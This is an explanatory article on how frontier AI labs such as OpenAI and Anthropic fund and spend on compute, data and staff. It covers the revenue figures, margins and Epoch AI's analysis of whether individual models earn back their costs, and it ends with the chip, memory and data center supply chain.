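# How AI labs depend on money, compute, data and revenue, and how this shapes their strategies

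## What frontier AI developers buy and how they pay for it

A frontier AI developer, or frontier lab, is a company or company division that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. The best-known independent labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google and Meta run labs inside much larger businesses, and China has several labs, including DeepSeek. They all buy much the same things: compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs the models), the electricity and buildings it needs, data for the models to learn from, and the time of researchers and engineers. They pay for these with money from investors, lenders, customers or a parent company.

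Spending and income form a cycle. A lab raises capital and spends it on compute, data and staff to make a model. Customers pay to use the model, and those payments, together with the hope of larger ones, persuade investors to supply more capital. Anthropic went through this cycle in a few months of 2026. It raised $65 billion in late May (Tully, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, 2026). An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's amended filing reported $17 billion of revenue between July and September (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). In November the company listed on Nasdaq and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

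### From capital to a model

A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly running text, code or images through the model, measuring how far the output is from the target, and adjusting the parameters slightly. The news site The Information reported that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, used that figure in its breakdown of company spending.

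Inference means running a trained model to answer users or do tasks. Epoch AI estimates that it cost Anthropic roughly $2.7 billion in 2025. A lab pays to train a model before earning any revenue from it, while inference costs grow with each customer request.

Research compute covers training and the experiments researchers run to find out what to train and how. A young company can spend far more on it than on inference. Z.ai, a Chinese lab that went public in January 2026, spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of 2025 and $9 million on inference, according to its listing documents.

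AI developers run their computing on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations. Nvidia's GPUs are the most familiar kind; Google designs its own, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. An accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion, not including the building to house them.

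Most of those buildings belong to hyperscalers, the companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. As of April 2026, they together expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). That sum is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings rather than on wages or power bills. A typical data center drawing one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs $38 billion in capex up front and then $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

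A lab that rents its compute has very little capital expenditure of its own. Anthropic's was $482 million in the first half of 2026, while its compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter alone. Nearly all of that $5.6 billion was an operating expense, and the firms that owned the machines recorded the capital expenditure behind it. Comparing labs by capital expenditure therefore greatly underestimates how much the ones that rent spend on compute.

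### From a model to revenue

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly inference. Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion in 2025 and inference costs of $2.7 billion, which leaves $1.8 billion, a gross margin of 40%. Training does not enter into that calculation. Once Epoch AI added research compute, staff and everything else, expenses reached $9.7 billion, more than twice revenue. So a lab can make money on each customer and still lose billions in a year, and both statements about it are correct. (These 2025 figures rest on projections that the press obtained in December of that year, so they are close estimates. Anthropic's 2026 figures come from its filings.)

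Annualized revenue is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so it measures a current rate rather than money already earned. OpenAI told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $40 billion annualized, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. The industry prefers annualized figures because AI developers grow so fast that a yearly total is out of date by the time it appears. However, a company has some freedom in choosing what to scale up. In October 2026 OpenAI gave its annualized revenue as about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). The best-known estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, $105 billion in Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026), dates from August, before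 that revision, and is probably somewhat too high.

Cash burn is the amount by which a company's cash spending exceeds the cash it receives in a period. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) cites people familiar with OpenAI's finances as saying the company was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026. Anthropic burned no cash in the first half of the year, when its operations brought in $3.93 billion and about $3.45 billion remained after capital expenditure.

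Yet Anthropic reported a loss of $80 billion for the same six months. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are debt that holders can exchange for shares. As the shares become more valuable, accounting rules treat the debt as a larger liability, although no cash leaves the company. Headlines about a lab's "loss" may refer to a net loss, which includes such changes, to an operating loss (the costs of running the business minus revenue) or to cash burn. For Anthropic in 2026, the three differed by tens of billions of dollars.

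### Three sources of funding

OpenAI and Anthropic are independent labs without a profitable parent company, so they must issue shares or borrow to cover any costs that exceed their revenue from customers. As of 2026, both mostly rent their computing capacity from cloud companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, as Epoch AI explains in its estimates of developers' computing power. Because the two labs repeatedly have to convince outsiders of their prospects, the public knows far more about their finances than about those of other AI developers.

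Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are divisions of companies that earn their profits elsewhere, chiefly from advertising. Each has to compete for chips inside its company, because the same chips could serve search, advertising or, at Google, paying cloud customers. It does not need to persuade lenders. Outsiders know little about how the chips are divided. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million "H100-equivalents" at the end of 2025 (the H100 is an Nvidia accelerator used as the unit of comparison). The range is wide largely because Google does not disclose the split. The parent companies' money is also limited. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. After that, the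 group as a whole would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

Some labs get most of their money from a founder's other business. DeepSeek is the standard example. Liang Wenfeng started it in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, the hedge fund he had co-founded. A lab with this kind of backing can ignore customers and outside investors for as long as the founder is willing to fund it and the other business can afford to. SpaceXAI is hard to classify because it is a division of Elon Musk's SpaceX and has his fortune behind it, but SpaceX also raised $75 billion from the public in June 2026.

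The categories also overlap because Google sells chips and cloud capacity to Anthropic, while its subsidiary DeepMind competes with Anthropic. Part of the money Anthropic raises therefore becomes revenue for a competitor's parent company.

### How fast the bill has grown

According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, November 2026), Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Annualized, the quarterly figure is close to $40 billion, about ninety times the 2023 total. OpenAI's compute spending has grown more slowly from a higher base, roughly tripling each year. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

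If spending quadruples every year, spending in all earlier years adds up to a third of the current year's (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 and so on). A lab on Anthropic's path therefore spends three times as much in its latest year as in all previous years combined. Savings from earlier sales cannot cover that, so either revenue must grow as fast as the compute bill or outside capital must fill the gap.

So far Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than its compute bill. By the second quarter of 2026 it was earning a little over two dollars for each dollar of compute cost, and its third-quarter revenue was about twelve times that of a year earlier. OpenAI, by contrast, had a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion, which was larger than its revenue.

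The supply of chips is growing too, though less steeply. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This rate can't be compared exactly with growth in dollars, because a dollar buys more computing power with each new generation of chips. But Epoch AI judges that OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, so their share of the total is rising. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025 and has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027.

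### Why one input cannot quickly replace another

Money is a lab's most flexible resource, but it cannot buy a working data center for next month. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that a site with power comes with a large grid connection, permits, equipment and a builder who has already started, all of which an empty field lacks. Labs and their suppliers therefore have to commit to data centers long before they know what customers will want.

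In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American compute infrastructure. Lenders then committed $34.5 billion to buy TPU systems for Anthropic to lease, paid out in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as the racks arrive. They committed about $15.2 billion more for five data centers before construction began. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, more than five times its November level. Nobody could have predicted that growth accurately enough in November to order the right amount of compute.

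Ordering too little compute is expensive. Anthropic had to fill the gap with compute on short-term commitments, which it says "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals. It named this as the main reason for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter, but that quarter also included a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations, which was larger than the loss. Anthropic's operating margin excluding such charges and stock-based pay, a better measure of the effect, fell from 19% to 15% in one quarter. Nolan attributes the drop largely to the price of short-term compute.

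Ordering too much compute could be worse. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic owes much of its compute spending whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. The same article reported that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Of the $895 billion that the company has committed in total, about $70 billion falls due by September 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue*. If sales stayed at their third-quarter level, Anthropic would bring in $68 billion over four quarters, so these commitments alone would take all of its revenue and leave nothing for salaries.

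Of the two independent labs' chief executives, OpenAI's Sam Altman has risked ordering too much compute and Anthropic's Dario Amodei too little. In December 2025 Amodei complained of "players who are YOLO-ing", which Kim, in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, reads as aimed at Altman. Kim thinks events have favored Altman because demand exceeded what Anthropic had ordered. Anthropic's shrinking margin supports that view, though OpenAI's cash burn counts against it. The outcome depends on whether paying work fills the capacity that both labs have reserved.

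Staff and compute are also poor substitutes for each other. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the chips sit idle or run pointless jobs unless somebody has ideas to test, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. One simple model of this, which Tadepalli takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, makes progress in AI software proportional to

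(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Under this formula, a lab that doubles its compute and keeps its labor unchanged speeds up by only 37%, because 2^0.45 is about 1.37. A lab that lost half its compute would need about 76% more labor to keep its old pace. The exponents are one researcher's assumption. The formula also lets a lab substitute one input for the other more easily than it could within a few months, when it can neither hire that many good people nor find useful work for them at once. "Labor" here includes work by AI systems, which make hiring less of a constraint but need compute to run.

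Buying more chips does not give a lab access to records that a hospital or publisher refuses to license, but the lab can use some of its compute to generate training material with models.

A lab can't quickly substitute one input for another, so it can have plenty of one and still be held back by a shortage of another. The input currently holding it back is its binding constraint. This constraint differs between labs and helps explain how each behaves. For Anthropic in late 2026, it seems to be compute. The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and was still paying extra for capacity at short notice. OpenAI had far more compute than Anthropic in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but depends much more on new capital to keep running. China's six leading AI firms have less revenue than either, about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic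 earn between them.

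## Where the compute budget goes and whether a model earns back its cost

A lab spends its compute budget on final training runs, experiments and inference. A final training run produces the model that the lab releases. Experiments are everything researchers run beforehand: small trial models, tests of new methods, batches of synthetic data (training material generated by other models) and complete models that the lab never releases. Inference serves existing customers, so managers have to decide how much compute to reserve for future models.

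### What the compute bill pays for

OpenAI expected to spend $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, according to documents it shared with investors that September, which reporters saw. It also listed $1 billion of research compute, a cost it was spreading over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI took that to mean two years and so estimated that OpenAI bought $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Epoch AI then combined research and training, because outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between them, and arrived at about $5 billion for research and development and roughly $2 billion for inference. Spending for the last quarter was projected, and the inference figure presumably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products.

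Little of the $5 billion went on final training runs. The most expensive was GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimated took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips and between 90 and 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of about $400 million, but the low ends together give $130 million and the high ends $1.2 billion, so the figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released or announced over a year cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research budget. Even if GPT-4.5 had cost the full $1.2 billion, final training runs would have taken only about a quarter of that budget.

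Was OpenAI unusual? Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and both publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how much calculation went into each one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, turned those estimates into dollars with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

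Utilization, the fraction of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice, was assumed to be 15% to 35% for ordinary training. Final training runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because a single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's training total and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

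If a news story's figure for the cost of training a model covers only the final run, the research budget behind the model was probably four to ten times larger. Labs spend most of that money learning what works. A competitor that learns this from publications, rumors or the model's own outputs can skip many of the experiments, so it should spend a larger share of its compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu don't claim that three companies are enough to settle the question.

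Anthropic's more recent accounts, taken from a filing, show that its compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times the $2.334 billion of a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third, by estimate, went to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). On that estimate, serving customers cost less than $3 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion, which would leave over 80% of revenue before any other direct costs, compared with about 40% in 2025.

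Research fell from nearly three quarters of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024 to about half in 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on inference and $8.3 billion on research compute in 2025. One reason for the shift is that ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users who pay nothing, and serving them used 40% to 50% of OpenAI's inference compute. Anthropic, by contrast, sells mainly to businesses.

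Labs almost never reveal how they divide their research compute. Anthropic did so for one week in July 2026. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute and AI-driven research about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is weak evidence because it covers only one week and Anthropic measured it itself, but there is nothing similar from competitors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. Anthropic says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

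### The argument that each model is profitable

If a lab spends most of its compute on models that have yet to earn anything, its annual result sets this year's sales against the cost of developing future products. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both argued that this makes their companies' finances look worse than they are. They say each model brings in more than it cost to develop, and the company loses money only because it is already paying for a much more expensive successor.

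Amodei set out the argument in August 2025, in an interview with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. He asked Collison to think of each model as a separate company. Suppose a lab spends $100 million on a model in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. In 2024 the lab also spends $1 billion on a second model, which brings in $2 billion in 2025, and in 2025 it spends $10 billion on a third. The first two models each bring in twice what they cost, but the lab loses $100 million in 2023, $800 million in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025.

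In general terms, let a model cost C to develop and return r times C a year later, and let development costs grow by a factor of g each year. In the year when the first model returns rC, the lab spends gC on the second, so its result for the year is

rC − gC = C(r − g).

In Amodei's example, each model returns twice its cost (r = 2) and its successor costs ten times as much to build (g = 10). If the current model's cost, C, is $100 million, the result is $100 million × (2 − 10), a loss of $800 million. Now suppose that g falls to 1.5 after the $10 billion model. That model returns $20 billion while its successor costs $15 billion, so the lab makes a profit of $5 billion. A model is profitable if r is above 1, but the company is profitable only if r is above g, so slower growth in costs can end the losses even if r stays the same. Amodei claims that for AI labs, r is between 1 and g.

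The returns have to exclude the revenue spent on inference, a cost Amodei left out to keep the example simple. A lab with a gross margin of 40% keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales, so a model needs revenue of 2.5 times its development cost to break even and 5 times to reach an r of 2.

Growth has been slower than in the example. Total compute spending, including inference, has been rising about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to You's estimates. At threefold growth (g = 3) and a 40% margin, a model would need revenue of 7.5 times its cost before the company as a whole made money.

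The formula treats r and g as independent, but in a competitive market r depends partly on g. A lab that slows its spending while others carry on will soon have a worse model than theirs, and some of its customers will leave, which lowers r just when the lab is relying on it. Cutting g is a safe route to profit if all the leading labs slow down together, or if customers find it hard to switch. Otherwise, the lab may start to shrink and still lose money.

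C is also hard to determine. Labs learn from failed experiments and from earlier models, and they don't keep a separate account for each release. Anyone testing the claim has to decide which research costs to assign to each model.

### Epoch AI's test of the argument on GPT-5

Sevilla and his colleagues at Epoch AI used press reports and OpenAI's public statements to estimate whether GPT-5 earned back its cost. OpenAI's finances are public only for the company as a whole, so they counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its main model: ChatGPT, programmers' access to the models, older models such as GPT-4o, and the update GPT-5.1. They measured that period from GPT-5's release on August 7, 2025 to the release of GPT-5.2 on December 11, a little over four months.

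Revenue is the easiest part to estimate. OpenAI took in just over $1 billion in July and was earning about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. Sevilla and colleagues assumed steady growth between those points and estimated an average of nearly $1.5 billion a month, or about $6 billion in total.

The estimate of inference costs starts with reports that OpenAI had a 33% gross margin on $13.1 billion of revenue in 2025, which implies $8.8 billion of inference costs. Allocating those costs in proportion to revenue and adding a little for servers and networking gives about $4 billion for the GPT-5 period. That leaves $2 billion of gross profit, a margin of about 30%, with a 90% confidence interval of 25% to 45%. Software companies typically have gross margins of 60% to 80%.

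The $4 billion reflects the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free. OpenAI reportedly spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025. If that were its only inference cost, its gross margin would be about 66%, close to that of an ordinary software company. OpenAI's core business therefore looks mediocre if free use is counted as a cost of sales, but good if it is counted as advertising.

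Other operating costs used up the remaining $2 billion. Staff cost about $1 billion, mostly paid in shares; sales and marketing cost about $0.5 billion; and offices, lawyers and administration cost about $0.2 billion. The central estimate of the operating margin before research spending is −5%, with a range from −30% to 10%. This estimate excludes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and including it would push OpenAI clearly into loss.

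The staff figure rests on a guess that 40% of employees' pay goes toward running models rather than developing them. The guess was meant to match inference's share of OpenAI's compute, but in the study's own figures for 2025, that share is about half. At 50%, staff costs would rise by about $0.3 billion and the margin would fall by about another five points, which would still leave it well inside the range.

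Sevilla and colleagues estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025: $8.3 billion on compute, $4.6 billion on staff, about $1 billion on data and the rest on overheads. They attributed to GPT-5 the research spending between April 16, when OpenAI released its previous major model, o3, and GPT-5's release on August 7. Because research spending was growing quickly, that period accounts for about 35% of the year's total, or $5 billion.

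GPT-5 therefore earned $2 billion of gross profit on $5 billion of research, which puts r in Amodei's formula at about 0.4. On those figures, the model itself lost money, and slower growth in spending would not have made it profitable.

The ranges come from a Monte Carlo analysis, in which the researchers drew thousands of random combinations of plausible inputs and recorded the spread of results. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the inputs but not about the choice of a four-month window, which the researchers admit is arbitrary. They think the window favors OpenAI, because some of the research behind GPT-5 went into earlier models such as o1. But some of the $5 billion will also have helped GPT-5's successors. In March 2026 the researchers raised the inference costs and lowered the marketing costs after people familiar with the matter gave them new information. Epoch AI has commercial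 relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic but says that neither company reviewed the work.

GPT-5's short life matters more than its margin. At $0.5 billion a month in gross profit, it would have needed about ten months to pay back its $5 billion development cost, but it had only four. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. Counting GPT-5.2 as part of the same family still leaves a loss. Three months of GPT-5.2 sales raise the family's gross profit to about $4 billion, but development costs rise to more than $7 billion. Three more months of sales might have closed the gap.

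Sevilla and colleagues think GPT-5 may have been worth building even if it never pays for itself, because a model can also attract customers who stay for the next one, persuade investors to fund it and teach researchers how to build it. They point to Uber, which lost $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. They also expect inference to get cheaper, and think advertising to free users could bring OpenAI between $2 billion and $15 billion a year.

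All of this is reasonable, but it differs from Altman and Amodei's claim that the models already cover their costs. Epoch AI argues that the models may be worth building even if they don't, because of what the company might earn later. Uber also kept its drivers and customers from one year to the next, whereas a lab has to replace its main product every few months.

### OpenAI's results since GPT-5

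OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The figures come from audited accounts that the journalist Ed Zitron made public and the *Financial Times* verified.

The audited revenue matches Epoch AI's figure almost exactly, but the audited costs are higher than its study implies. If the study's margin for the GPT-5 months had held all year, running the models would have cost about $14 billion. Adding $15 billion for research and roughly $2.6 billion for Microsoft's revenue share brings the total to a little over $31 billion, nearly $3 billion less than the auditors found. That is close for an estimate that outsiders pieced together from press reports, and the gap suggests that the study, if anything, made OpenAI's finances look better than they were.

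OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss, which leaves out certain costs, grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). As a share of revenue, the loss fell from 150% to 109%.

These figures imply that costs rose from about $16.8 billion to $20.9 billion, so OpenAI spent an extra $1.24 for each extra dollar of revenue. But revenue grew by 49% and costs by 24%, and at those rates revenue would catch up with costs in about four quarters. That forecast is weak because it relies on one good quarter, and revenue had grown by only 18% in the quarter before.

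At the third quarter's rate, OpenAI would lose about $44 billion in a year. More than a year after releasing GPT-5, it still depends on investors for about half of its spending.

### Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute

In its filing, Anthropic reports its "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by total compute and infrastructure costs. The table combines figures from Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Tully, and *Anthropic*, a company profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. The compute costs for the first and last quarters of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 are calculated from the other figures.

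| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion | $0.40 |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.69 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The compute bill includes research, so this isn't a gross margin, and the improvement is more impressive as a result. By early 2026, Anthropic's sales covered its inference, experiments and training runs, with money left over for salaries.

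The ratio fell in the third quarter. Anthropic added $6.8 billion of revenue with $2.2 billion of extra compute between the first and second quarters, but $5.4 billion of revenue with $4.3 billion of extra compute between the second and third. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that short-term capacity accounted for $5 billion of the third-quarter compute bill, and that the quarter's operating loss followed a $974 million profit in the second. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next. Adding this back would raise the ratio to only about $1.78, so price cuts explain a small part of the fall.

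These accounts allow a rough version of the GPT-5 test. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent at most $3 billion on serving customers, which left at least $13.3 billion of its revenue. Its total expenses in 2025, including inference for that year's customers, were about $9.7 billion according to Epoch AI's breakdown. Anthropic therefore earned back everything it spent in 2025 within the first six months of 2026, so r was above 1 even by this strict measure.

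The comparison still makes Anthropic look somewhat better than it should. Some of the research behind the models it sold in the spring took place in 2026. Anthropic also counts sales through cloud companies in full, before they take their cut, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. But neither effect looks large enough to bring r near GPT-5's 0.4.

Amodei's argument describes Anthropic in 2026 much better than it described OpenAI in 2025. Anthropic met the stricter condition for a while: its compute bill nearly quadrupled in a year, yet it still made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half. The formula doesn't lead one to expect this without a slowdown in spending growth, but revenue grew fourteenfold and r overtook g. Such growth cannot last, and Anthropic itself expects its revenue growth to slow, possibly by a lot.

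Anthropic's cash position is stronger still. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. Parekh points out that by the end of June, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion of it. In five years it had used less than $10 billion of its investors' money, a smaller sum than OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter alone.

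### Why Anthropic's $80 billion loss says little about its business

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, five times its revenue. Its operating loss was $693 million. Nearly all of the difference came from revaluing its convertible notes and related agreements.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through notes that convert into ten million shares, at $100 each. Investors then value the shares at $250 each. The notes can now be exchanged for $2.5 billion of shares, so the company has to list them as a $2.5 billion liability and record the $1.5 billion increase as a loss. When the notes convert, the liability disappears and the investor becomes a shareholder.

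The increase in this example is close to Anthropic's actual increase. Investors valued the company at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May. Revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments produced a charge of $72.4 billion, and agreements to sell more such notes produced most of another $8.8 billion. Smaller items in Anthropic's favor reduce the total to $80.7 billion. If the company's valuation had fallen, the same rules would have produced a gain.

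The charge reflects a real cost to the other shareholders, because noteholders end up with a stake worth more than they paid for it. But it concerns how the owners divide the company among themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, dismisses the loss as the effect of a rising share price on notes that had effectively already converted.

The same thing happened in the third quarter, when revaluations accounted for $21.9 billion of a $23.3 billion net loss. At OpenAI, revaluations of investors' conversion rights also reportedly made up half of the net loss in the first six months of 2025. Its net loss for the full year was $60.4 billion, nearly three times its operating loss.

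The adjusted profits that labs prefer to quote have the opposite fault, because they leave out real costs. Anthropic's adjusted profit of $1.62 billion for the first half excludes the shares it gives employees, who would otherwise want more cash. With stock pay and the other excluded items counted, Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million, about 4% of revenue.

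## Who makes the chips, memory and data centers

Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to companies that rent out data centers. Those companies buy accelerators from a handful of designers, who depend on one manufacturer in Taiwan and three makers of memory. When the chip and memory factories are full, a lab can outbid other customers, but the total supply of chips won't grow until someone builds more capacity, which usually takes years.

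### From a chip design to a running server

Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design nearly all the accelerators that US labs use. Broadcom turns Google's plans for its TPUs into a chip that a factory can produce. A new design typically takes two to three years to reach volume production.

All four depend on TSMC in Taiwan for their logic dies, the silicon that does the calculations, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The German firm Carl Zeiss makes the mirrors that steer the light in these machines, because glass lenses would absorb it. In October 2026 TSMC announced another factory for 3-nanometer chips, the generation that the next accelerators will use, and it expects production to start in the first half of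 2028. It had nearly 25 projects under construction at the time, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's earnings call.

TSMC also does advanced packaging, which joins the logic chip to its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Packaging was the main shortage from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four designers took nearly all of TSMC's output. TSMC expanded through 2025, and the shortage eased within about a year, which is much less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

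The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A new plant takes at least two years to build and equip, according to *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* by the Canadian think tank CIGI.

Server assembly is more competitive, with Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and several others in the business. Installation is quick. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that its hardware started earning money about three months after delivery, and by the end of that year it said this took weeks.

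Dozens of developers can construct the building. Epoch AI assumes the first servers are working 150 days after the roof is finished, unless cooling or power is late. Quartz (2026) reported that the fastest projected time for a whole campus to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt was 12 months, at Colossus 2, the Memphis site of xAI (now SpaceXAI). Getting electricity often takes longer. A grid connection can take several years, and usually only the local utility can provide one. Developers who generate their own power have to wait for gas turbines from three main manufacturers.

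### What a gigawatt costs

Servers make up 60% of the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data center, which Epoch AI put at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year. That percentage refers to annual cost, so the up-front spending first has to become a yearly amount:

annual cost = up-front cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the number of years the equipment lasts. Epoch AI multiplies the up-front cost of servers and networking by 0.24 and that of buildings by 0.13, because buildings last longer. The total is $8.5 billion a year, including about $5.1 billion for servers. These factors imply that roughly $24 billion of the $38 billion up-front cost is for servers and networking, and $14 billion is for the building, substations and other long-lived items.

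Electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total. The model assumes that the site uses 71% of its capacity on average, that cooling and other overheads add 14%, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the price of power would raise the total annual cost by only 7%, but a finished data center incurs about $21 million a day in capital costs while it waits for a grid connection. Developers therefore have good reason to pay for expensive turbines if they get the site running sooner.

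How long the servers stay useful matters far more. If they last three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion, and if they last seven, it falls to $7 billion. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in an August 2026 interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, that rent is usually $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. An owner with annual costs of $8.5 million per megawatt, Epoch AI's figure, would make a decent profit at that rent, but would lose money at the lower end if the servers were obsolete after three years.

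Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI earlier estimated $44 billion per gigawatt, including $30 billion for computing hardware, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said up to $50 billion. The $34.5 billion loan for Anthropic's TPU systems covers slightly more than a gigawatt, and the $15.2 billion for its buildings covers 1.43 gigawatts. Together, that is around $45 billion per gigawatt, not counting any money the developers put in themselves. The $38 billion figure is for a grid-connected site with Nvidia's GB200 servers, owned by a hyperscaler, so it is probably low for a lab that rents from smaller companies.

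### Why memory is the largest part of a chip's cost

High-bandwidth memory, or HBM, is made of memory chips stacked on top of one another right beside the logic die. A model has to read its parameters from memory each time it produces a piece of text, and the arithmetic units sit idle until the data arrives. Bigger models and longer conversations also need more memory, so designers have added more. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, twice as much as the earlier H200, and Google's latest TPUs also have more than their predecessors.

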